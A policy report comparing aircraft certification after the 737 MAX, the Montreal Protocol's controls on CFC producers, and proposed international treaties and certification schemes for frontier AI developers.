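After Credit Suisse, few host countries would rely entirely on a foreign bank's home supervisor. Aviation authorities must likewise decide how far to rely on the manufacturer's home authority for every imported aircraft. Airbus and Boeing build nearly all the world's large passenger jets, and their home authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), do most of the checking. But any other state can keep an aircraft out of its own airspace, as dozens did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.

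### Certified at home, validated abroad

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each member state sets safety standards for the aircraft on its register and oversees them. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that writes common standards but does not certify aircraft.

A company with a new aircraft design applies to its home authority for a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets that country's standards. It then needs approval from every country where it wants to sell. According to GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, an importing authority can accept the home certificate, validate it by checking the design against local standards, or certify the aircraft from scratch. Few certify from scratch, because the work is so complex.

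Bilateral agreements settle in advance much of how aviation regulators validate products approved abroad. The United States has agreements with the European Union and 22 other partners. Regulators usually validate simple products quickly, while a new design or technology can lead to a long technical review. From 2019 to 2021, American companies submitted almost 4,000 applications for validation abroad, and the FAA validated about 1,000 foreign products, over 90% of them from the EU, Canada and Brazil.

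### What the group of four decides

The authorities of the United States, the EU, Canada and Brazil, which are home to Boeing, Airbus, Bombardier and Embraer, also work together as the Certification Management Team. They signed its charter in September 2015, according to EASA's *Certification Management Team (CMT)*. Manufacturers had asked for a single agreement among the four. The Certification Management Team's *Terms of Reference* (2020) records that officials thought the legal obstacles might be insurmountable and that the negotiations could take many years. The authorities instead kept their bilateral agreements and set up the team to make those agreements work more alike.

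The team agrees on guidance, how to interpret existing rules and what counts as proof that a design complies, but it cannot write regulations. It works by consensus, and each authority then changes its own documents. A dispute over a particular aircraft stays with the two authorities concerned, although they can refer it to the team if it has wider implications. For large aircraft, representatives of all four authorities sign each decision, according to the FAA's *Certification Authorities for Transport Airplanes (CATA)*.

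The Certification Management Team's *Collaboration Strategy 2025-2030* (2024) sets out three ways in which one member can rely on another. If Brazil certified a new Embraer jet, for example, the FAA could do any of the following:

- Treat Brazil's approval as valid in the United States without issuing its own.
- Issue its own approval without any technical review.
- Check the riskiest parts of the design under an agreed work plan and rely on Brazil for the rest.

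The four authorities want to accept each other's approvals in full, though they acknowledge that challenges remain. They want this partly because they have more aircraft to certify at home and more applications to validate from countries that have recently begun designing aircraft. Skipping checks on each other's products frees engineers to examine products from those countries.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

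Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012. The FAA approved the plane in March 2017 as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to show only that the parts it had changed, and any parts those changes affected, met the rules.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

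Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate this way, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the designs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of a multinational inquiry, found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, some with little experience of key parts of the aircraft. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made the approvals. It did not object to delegation itself.

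The FAA also had an outdated picture of MCAS. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, which required moving the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, compared with 0.6 degrees in an early safety analysis. Boeing did not consistently update its safety documents to match. MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of what the software did.

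Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the changes. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's 737 pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

A Lion Air MAX crashed soon after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). On both flights, a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately correct the resulting movement, but the crews were dealing with several alarms at once.

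The FAA had a chance to act between the crashes. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for regaining control. The next month, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

### Grounding the aircraft without the FAA

China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy, but Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU grounded it on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths, and the United States grounded it a few hours later. Other countries had usually waited for the aircraft's home authority to act, but this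 time the FAA was among the last to do so.

In April the FAA invited foreign experts to review its work. The team had an independent chairman and 28 members, from the FAA, the US space agency NASA and nine foreign authorities. It spent two weeks examining Boeing's files, even though it included officials from China, which was developing a competitor to the MAX. But the FAA had set the team's remit, which excluded deciding when the MAX should fly again.

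The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed designs, but that the procedure did not adequately cover the combined effects of many small changes. Nobody had given the FAA a complete assessment of MCAS as a single system. The FAA also employed very few experts on how people interact with machines. The team's chairman, Christopher Hart, warned that as aircraft become more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily make them safe.

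The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and Brazil followed a week later. Canada and the EU carried out their own reviews and test flights and added conditions.

| Authority | Grounded, March 2019 | Allowed its return | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13th | November 2020 | Software that compares both sensors, rewiring, simulator training, a test flight for each aircraft |
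| Canada | 13th | January 2021 | Similar changes, plus a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning and more training |
| European Union | 12th | January 2021 | Similar changes and the same option to silence the warning, plus a temporary ban on some high-precision landings |
| China | 11th | December 2021; airline flights resumed in January 2023 | Changes to software and hardware, pilot training |
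| Indonesia | 11th | December 2021 | Required changes, then checks by airlines and government inspectors |

### Trust after the home authority's mistake

Foreign authorities had approved the MAX before the crashes and missed the fault too. An authority that validates an aircraft relies largely on what the manufacturer and the home authority disclose, and it concentrates on new features and on differences between the two sets of rules. If the home authority does not know how important a feature is, it can't warn anyone else about it. Under mutual recognition, other countries therefore repeated the FAA's mistake when they accepted its certificate.

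The inquiry's findings were a blow to the FAA's long-standing leadership among aviation authorities, as AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* observed. Fourteen manufacturers and trade groups later told GAO that foreign authorities were asking for more data and that approval times had become unpredictable, partly because those authorities trusted the FAA less. Manufacturers have an interest in quick approvals, and GAO's study lacks the EU and Chinese authorities' account of the delays because both declined to take part. GAO did interview officials from the Brazilian, Canadian and Japanese authorities. The FAA could not confirm or refute the manufacturers' account because it had never measured how well the system worked.

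Mutual recognition survived. A US law of December 2020 tightened the FAA's control over delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and EASA adopted the FAA's order. The group of four still aims to accept each other's approvals in full, but its 2024 strategy includes a programme to keep checking whether their confidence in each other is justified.

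The 737 MAX case supports having several competent authorities even when there are only two large manufacturers. Canada and the EU could set their own terms because they had engineers and test pilots who understood the aircraft. A small country without such experts could at least compare several expert opinions. If only the FAA had been able to assess the MAX, other countries could still have grounded it, but they would have had much less basis for deciding when to let it fly again.

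### The C919 and a newcomer's home authority

The state-run Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) built the C919 to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. China certified it in September 2022, and it first carried paying passengers in May 2023 (HK01, *C919國產引擎據報適航取證收尾 長江-1000A油耗較進口降7%*). COMAC is still a very small competitor. It delivered 11 C919s in the first nine months of 2026 (Global Times, *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level*, 2026). Airbus delivered 547 aircraft of all types in the same period (CAPA, *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026*, 2026).

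China is not a member of the group of four, but it does not need to be one to get European approval. It signed an aviation safety agreement with the EU in May 2019. HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* reported that the head of EASA estimated in 2025 that validating the C919 could take three to six years, which would mean approval between 2028 and 2031. COMAC has reportedly not applied to the FAA.

EASA's pilots have been testing the C919 in Shanghai, including in deliberate stalls. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) cited two unnamed sources who said in July that the flights were nearly finished. The flights were part of the third of four steps, and the sources cautioned that approval was not imminent. *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) reported that EASA had still not validated the aircraft in late November.

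EASA is the home authority of Airbus, COMAC's main competitor, so a long validation could look like protectionism. The public evidence does not show whether it is. The sources in Shanghai described only small software corrections, but EASA also has to examine COMAC and its home authority, which it knows much less well than Boeing and the FAA.

China is seeking approval one country at a time. Laos and Brunei have accepted the C909, a smaller COMAC jet, and Indonesia approved it after evacuation tests and 100 hours of proving flights. On 9 November 2026, China signed a memorandum with Thailand on accepting products that China has certified. Wu notes that each country still makes the final decision. Western approval would help, because other authorities could base their own reviews on it. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that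 a Malaysia Aviation Group executive expected Western approval to widen the C919's opportunities.

The US government can slow production of COMAC's C919 without reviewing the aircraft, because its engines come from a joint venture between the American company GE Aerospace and France's Safran. An unnamed source cited in Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* (2026) said COMAC has to seek American export approval for each engine. Another source expected COMAC to deliver only about 15 aircraft in 2026, against an original target of 28. Chinese AI developers similarly depend on American chip exports.

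### Would aviation-style testing suit AI?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes modelling AI regulation on the FAA. As in the legislation he outlined in November, outsiders would test models and the government could block any that failed. The tests would apply above a computation threshold and cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Unlike the Boeing employees who approved parts of the MAX, they would not work for the developer. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI do not work for those companies either.

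The newsletter Regroup Playbook instead proposes the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model, because that body sets common safety rules and leaves commercial disputes to separate negotiations. Other proposals would certify whole jurisdictions, requiring a country's regulator to meet the standard as well as its companies.

AI has no equivalent of aviation's safety standards. American and European guidance sets a target of about one in a billion flight hours for a failure that could destroy an airliner. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets that target because they know how often many of the parts fail. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a language model will help someone make a weapon. Regroup Playbook acknowledges that companies hoping to audit AI models have no globally recognised benchmark to test them against.

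Aviation also has an accident record long enough to show when something is wrong. In the five years before the 2019 review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX had two fatal crashes in somewhat more than half a million flights, roughly ten times that rate. A frontier model may be replaced within months, before anyone has collected a useful record of its failures, and its successor may fail in different ways.

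Aircraft certification is too slow to transfer easily to AI. The MAX took almost five years from application to approval, even though it was a revision of an older design. If validating an AI model took as long as validating the C919, developers would have released several newer generations of models before it finished. An AI authority would have to test each model in weeks, and would probably have to approve both the model and the developer's methods.

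Even aviation authorities have not settled how to certify AI. The group of four's strategy for 2025 to 2030 lists common requirements for machine learning in large aircraft among the things its members still have to agree on. MCAS was far simpler than a language model, and Boeing's engineers wrote its rules themselves, yet the FAA did not understand how it would behave with a faulty sensor and a startled crew.

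Aviation's way of reporting accidents would be easier to copy. Pilots, airlines and manufacturers can report honest mistakes with some protection from punishment. The protection doesn't cover gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Investigators share what they learn with other countries. AI developers might disclose more near misses under similar protection, and governments could then pass on warnings before anyone had agreed on the standard a model must meet.

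Host countries could only partly copy the power to ground an aircraft. In 2019, governments knew where every Boeing 737 MAX was and could stop it from taking off. Host countries could similarly order a developer to withdraw a closed model, but they could not recall an open-weight one.

Amodei thinks the comparison with aircraft may not hold for long. If the most powerful systems come to threaten humanity as a whole, he thinks they may need stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear materials that could be made into weapons.

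## Producers of ozone-depleting chemicals

In the 1980s, chemicals from a small number of companies were thinning the ozone layer, which shields everyone from ultraviolet light. Governments couldn't keep these gases out the way they can ground a foreign aircraft, because the gases drift around the world. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals. The treaty needed only the main consuming states to take effect. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, and none of them has a veto over its limits.

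The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow plastic foam, propel aerosols and clean circuit boards. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

### Nineteen producers in nine countries

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, listed the makers of the two most common ozone-depleting gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982). Nineteen of the listed companies were still producing in 1981.

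| Home state | Producers reporting in 1981 |
|---|---|
| United States | Allied, DuPont, Essex (Racon), Kaiser, Pennwalt |
| Japan | Asahi Glass, Daikin, Mitsui Fluorochemicals, Showa Denko |
| Britain | ICI, ISC |
| France | Chloé Chimie, Ugine Kuhlmann |
| West Germany | Hoechst, Kali-Chemie |
| Australia | Australian Fluorine Chemical |
| Canada | DuPont Canada |
| Italy | Montefluos |
| Netherlands | Akzo |

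The list leaves out two Indian companies and the state plants of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. By the association's estimates, the nineteen producers listed made about 84% of the world total, though it had to guess Soviet output by assuming that earlier growth had continued.

DuPont was the largest producer. It had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity in the mid-1970s, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy. In late 1986 the environmental writer Peter Montague still put its share of world output at 20% to 25%. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives the reporting companies' 1986 output of the two gases as 749,000 tonnes, of which the European Community made half and the United States just under a third.

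### Why the producers accepted limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, but most European governments did not. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the ban caused American producers to lose about 20% of the global market and left them with idle plants, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

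DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). The company then stopped, because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont came to expect strict American rules. If Europe did not adopt similar ones, the company would again lose ground to its European rivals. In September 1986 it endorsed worldwide limits.

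Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also expected to profit. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and they were hard enough to make that few companies could compete. Buyers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. Only governments could create this market, by restricting the cheaper CFCs.

DuPont decided in March 1988 to stop making CFCs altogether, within days of a scientific panel's finding that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Its executives said they had followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during the week of the decision. But DuPont had restarted its research on substitutes in 1986, so by 1988 it had much less to lose. The new evidence probably explains the timing, but the company could afford to act on it because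 it had the prospect of a replacement business.

European producers suspected that DuPont had a substitute ready, and France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. After governments signed it, though, thirteen producers pooled their tests of whether the substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment, then competed to sell the substitutes.

The change was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe thought the main losers would be small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not make the new chemicals. At first, a few multinationals held the patents on one family of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), but companies in developing countries later patented their own processes,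 according to the American think tank C2ES (2015).

### Making it costly to stay out

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. A government could therefore ratify early without the risk that its own industry would be bound while its main competitors were not.

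The rule also gave the largest consumers great influence. The European Community used about 259,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1986, equal to roughly a third of the reporting companies' output. Without the Community, nearly every other large consumer would have had to join. The United States ratified in April 1988, and the Community followed on 16 December, about two weeks before the starting date.

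Members first had to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs, then cut them in two steps. Developing countries that used only small amounts of CFCs could wait ten years longer.

| Limit on CFCs, as a share of the baseline | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 80% | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| 50% | July 1998 | July 2008 |

The baseline for industrial countries was 1986. Each gas was weighted by how much ozone it could destroy, so a tonne of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. A country could choose which gases to cut as long as its weighted total stayed within its limit. Members with small industries could also transfer production rights to each other, which let companies close their least efficient plants first.

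By themselves, these limits would have made it more attractive to stay outside. A country with no limits could have taken over the production that members gave up, and sold them cheap refrigerators. Economists who study stable coalitions regard this kind of gain as a central threat to voluntary agreements. The treaty countered it with restrictions on trade with non-members, which came in stages:

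- Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's start.
- They would then list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and ban imports of those too.
- Within five years they would decide whether they could also ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

They concluded in 1993 that the last of these bans was not feasible, because a circuit board cleaned with CFC-113 looks the same as one cleaned without it.

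The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members through its definition of consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 20,000, half of it to non-members, its counted consumption would rise from 80,000 tonnes to 90,000, and its own customers would have to use less. Also from 1993, developing-country members could not export CFCs to non-members at all.

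A non-member could avoid the import bans if it had submitted its data and the members agreed that it was complying fully. It would then face the same limits as a member but have no vote. The rules seem to have affected governments outside the treaty quickly. McDonald reports that in November 1987 Taiwan removed eight CFCs from a list of chemicals it was encouraging its industries to make, though one company there still planned to start production in 1989.

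Members had to report their 1986 production, imports and exports within three months of joining, and then report every year. Member governments therefore learned whether the others' combined use was falling, but had no inspectors to check the figures. According to McDonald, the secretariat kept the national data confidential, which protected companies' secrets but also prevented outsiders from spotting errors.

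The treaty bound governments, and each then had to control its own companies. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave American producers and importers allowances that shrank each year. Companies could trade allowances, but the seller gave up an extra 1% of the amount sold. For CFC-11, DuPont's baseline allowance was about 32,000 tonnes and Allied-Signal's about 23,000, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. A new producer would have had to fit within the American total, and the treaty's other members would not have had to renegotiate anything.

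Members could also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without asking every country to ratify again. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, they could decide by a two-thirds majority representing at least half of members' consumption of the chemicals. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it. This avoided the deadlock that consensus has caused among the nuclear suppliers. Other changes, such as adding a new chemical, required amendments, which bound only the countries that ratified them.

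The first version of the Montreal Protocol was a compromise. Environmental groups and scientists thought its 50% cut in CFCs was much too small, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, while an industry group expected even that to cost the United States at least $1 billion by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they moved the deadline up to 1996 for industrial countries. Developing countries had until 2010.

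### The fund that brought in China and India

Trade restrictions worked best on countries that needed to sell to members of the Montreal Protocol. China and India had enough potential customers at home to build their own industries, and neither had joined by October 1989. McDonald thought they were waiting to see how much help they would get.

The ten-year delay gave developing countries some reason to join. It applied to those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year, as long as they stayed below that amount. A country with a billion people could use up to 300,000 tonnes a year, more than the United States had made of the two main CFCs in 1986. The treaty could have failed without China and India even if every other country had kept to it, and once they joined, they still had to be persuaded not to use their full allowance.

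Developing countries pointed out that industrial countries used more than 80% of the CFCs and had caused the problem. They wanted money and technology before giving up cheap refrigerators. At the London meeting in June 1990, industrial countries agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The initial budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

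A factory owner in a country outside the treaty would now have to pay for new equipment that competitors in member countries could get through the fund. Industrial countries also promised easier access to technology but refused to make their companies license it, so DuPont and its rivals kept their patents.

The fund's governing committee has equal numbers of members from industrial and developing countries. The London meeting also changed the voting rule for tighter limits, which now required majorities in both groups instead of giving weight to consumption. This gave newcomers a collective say over the rules, but no single country could block a tighter limit.

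### Finding a breach in the air

For years the reported figures suggested that the treaty had ended CFC production. Old foam and refrigerators would still leak CFCs, but emissions should have declined as this stock ran down. In 2018 American government scientists and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but only half as fast between 2015 and 2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north.

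The team then used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate the emissions behind these readings. The average was 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 for 2002 to 2012. The increase was 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, though more detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of it. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. The team concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

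The first clue to the source of the CFC-11 came from an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. The researchers traced the winds backwards and found that the polluted air had come from that region.

The next year, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) located much of the source. The study used data from two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 spiked whenever a plume of polluted air passed over, and the spikes had grown since 2012. Computer models that used weather data to simulate how such plumes travel pointed mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to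 eastern China*.

Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of a banned ozone-depleting chemical from 2014 to 2017 than from 2008 to 2012. This accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no similar rise. Nobody could locate the source of the rest, because the monitoring network has too few stations to cover every region.

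Air samples could trace CFC-11 to a province but not to a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached manufacturers and found eight Chinese companies in four provinces using CFC-11 to make plastic foam, according to Climate Home News. The Conversation (2019) reported that Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. The authorities also stepped up inspections in 2018 and 2019, but inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied.

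Global CFC-11 emissions nevertheless fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly where they had been before the increase. Eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 a year before 2013, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). Publicity and enforcement probably caused much of the fall, since it followed so soon after them. But the foam made with CFC-11 in the meantime will keep leaking it for many years.

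The monitoring was sensitive enough to detect an increase equal to less than 2% of what the reporting companies had produced in 1986, without anyone having to enter a factory. But about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first published evidence, and once the source was known, only China could close the plants.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

AI starts with an advantage because the ten developers within a year of the frontier in September 2026 were based in only two countries, whereas the CFC producers were based in nine, even without India and the Soviet bloc. The United States and China could copy the entry-into-force rule by agreeing that limits would begin only once both had ratified. A rule based on shares of the world's training computation would be harder to apply, because few developers publish how much they use.

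Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with HFCs and still sell refrigerators, but AI developers have no comparable general substitute. A model that finds security flaws for a company's engineers can also find them for an attacker, so removing a dangerous capability often removes something customers want. Partial substitutes exist, such as releasing a closed model instead of an open-weight one.

AI companies' profits would also depend on what the rules required. Large developers could gain from compulsory testing, as critics of Amodei's plan suspect. The CFC case suggests that an agreement can still work when companies hope to profit from it, provided governments decide the rules. But companies would find a limit on training much less attractive. DuPont gave up an old, low-margin product in the hope of selling a more profitable one, whereas frontier developers would be holding back their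 most valuable product.

AI development is much harder to monitor from afar than CFCs are. Satellites can show large data centres and their cooling equipment, but not which computations the chips are running. Outsiders can test a released model, but without inspectors or whistleblowers, a foreign government may have no way to detect one that a company uses only internally.

Trade restrictions would transfer better to AI. Members of an agreement could refuse to buy models from non-members or sell them chips, and some proposals for certifying AI developers include such penalties. These would put most pressure on countries such as France or Saudi Arabia, and less on the United States and China, which have big markets of their own, as China and India did in 1989. Customs officers also can't stop a download of open weights, and software written by a banned model would be as hard to recognise as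 a circuit board cleaned with CFCs.

The extra time that the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries may be the hardest part to copy for AI. Ten more years of CFC use did limited damage because these countries started from a low level and the harm built up gradually. Chinese developers were only four to nine months behind American ones in 2026, so even a one-year exemption from a limit on training could let them take the lead. An AI agreement would probably have to bind China and the United States from the same day and offer latecomers something other than time, such as money or access to models they could not build themselves.

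## Proposed treaties and certification schemes for AI developers

Several proposals for overseeing AI developers would attract latecomers by offering them access to chips, markets or research results instead of extra time. Members would share these benefits and withhold them from everyone else. Four of these proposals would create very different forums because they differ on whether China should belong and whether anyone should be training more capable models at all.

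Some of the demand for a joint arrangement now comes from inside the industry. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They warned that such tools do not exist yet. Among the signatories, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the companies to design them voluntarily before the government steps in.

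### Four designs

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that an International AI Organization oversee developers indirectly, by certifying each country whose rules met an agreed minimum and whose regulator enforced them. The International Civil Aviation Organization already audits countries in this way, as does the Financial Action Task Force, which examines controls on money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes such checks as somewhat more intrusive than self-reporting under the Paris climate agreement.

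Members would enforce the certificates by banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a similar power to bar airlines whose home regulators fall short of international standards.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. If Saudi Arabia lost its certificate, for example, Japan would have to restrict trade with it or risk losing its own certificate. Governments would therefore have to coordinate to let a rule-breaker go unpunished, whereas usually it is punishment that requires coordination.

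Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start an international organisation for civilian AI and let trade pressure bring in the rest. They expected progress to be slower for military and intelligence systems, over which the organisation would have no authority.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose allowing only one advanced AI developer in the world. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual work. MAGIC's member states would support a single, highly secure facility, forbid anyone else to train a model using more than about 10^24 FLOP, and require cloud companies to block larger training runs. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the same plan.

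MAGIC's researchers would first try to build safer versions of existing models, and would move on to more capable ones only after proving the new versions safe. Members would share the benefits, which might begin with medical discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that one centre might progress more slowly than many separate research groups, and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead. They do not address whether governments would agree to any of this. Relying on cloud companies is another weakness, because Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres and would have to police themselves.

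In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition that would begin with democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules so that companies faced compatible requirements, and would help defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Members would have to reject the use of AI for repression. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he proposes no joint inspectorate.

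*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the race to build superintelligence altogether. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They fear that it would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods.

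The draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. It would also ban further training of existing models if that training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The halt could last for decades, though people could keep using existing models. It would affect even developers that use relatively little computation, such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times the 10^24 limit to train.

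At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the agreement's governing council. Its decisions would need both countries' consent, and either could veto proposals from the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would last only thirty days without the council's approval.

| Design | Who belongs | Who has to comply | How members check | What outsiders lose |
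|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | Potentially any country, perhaps starting with a few major players | National regulators, and through them civilian developers | Audits of each country's rules and regulator | Sales of goods made with AI; possibly chips |
| One multinational developer (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Open to all, perhaps led by the US and China | All other developers, above 10^24 FLOP | Cloud companies block large runs; members check each other | Chips and chipmaking equipment; a share of the benefits |
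| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Companies, under each member's own law | No joint inspectorate proposed | Chips and chipmaking equipment for adversaries; shared defence |
| Halt to superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Potentially all countries, with the US and China in charge | All developers and many researchers | Chip register, inspectors, interviews and intelligence | Chips and chipmaking equipment; risk of sanctions or force |

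### What each design assumes about rivals

Both Amodei and Scher's group think advanced AI could threaten humanity, but they disagree about whether developers can make it safe in time. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he thinks careful developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to give such AI human values, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than governments tolerate from other technologies. A coalition that merely slows development would postpone the disaster if Scher's group is right, but a halt lasting decades would give up enormous benefits for little gain if Amodei is right.

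Their views of the danger also affect how they treat China. Amodei's coalition would at first exclude China and its developers. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety separately while keeping its export controls. Such coordination may be difficult if Beijing sees the coalition mainly as a military alliance designed to keep China behind.

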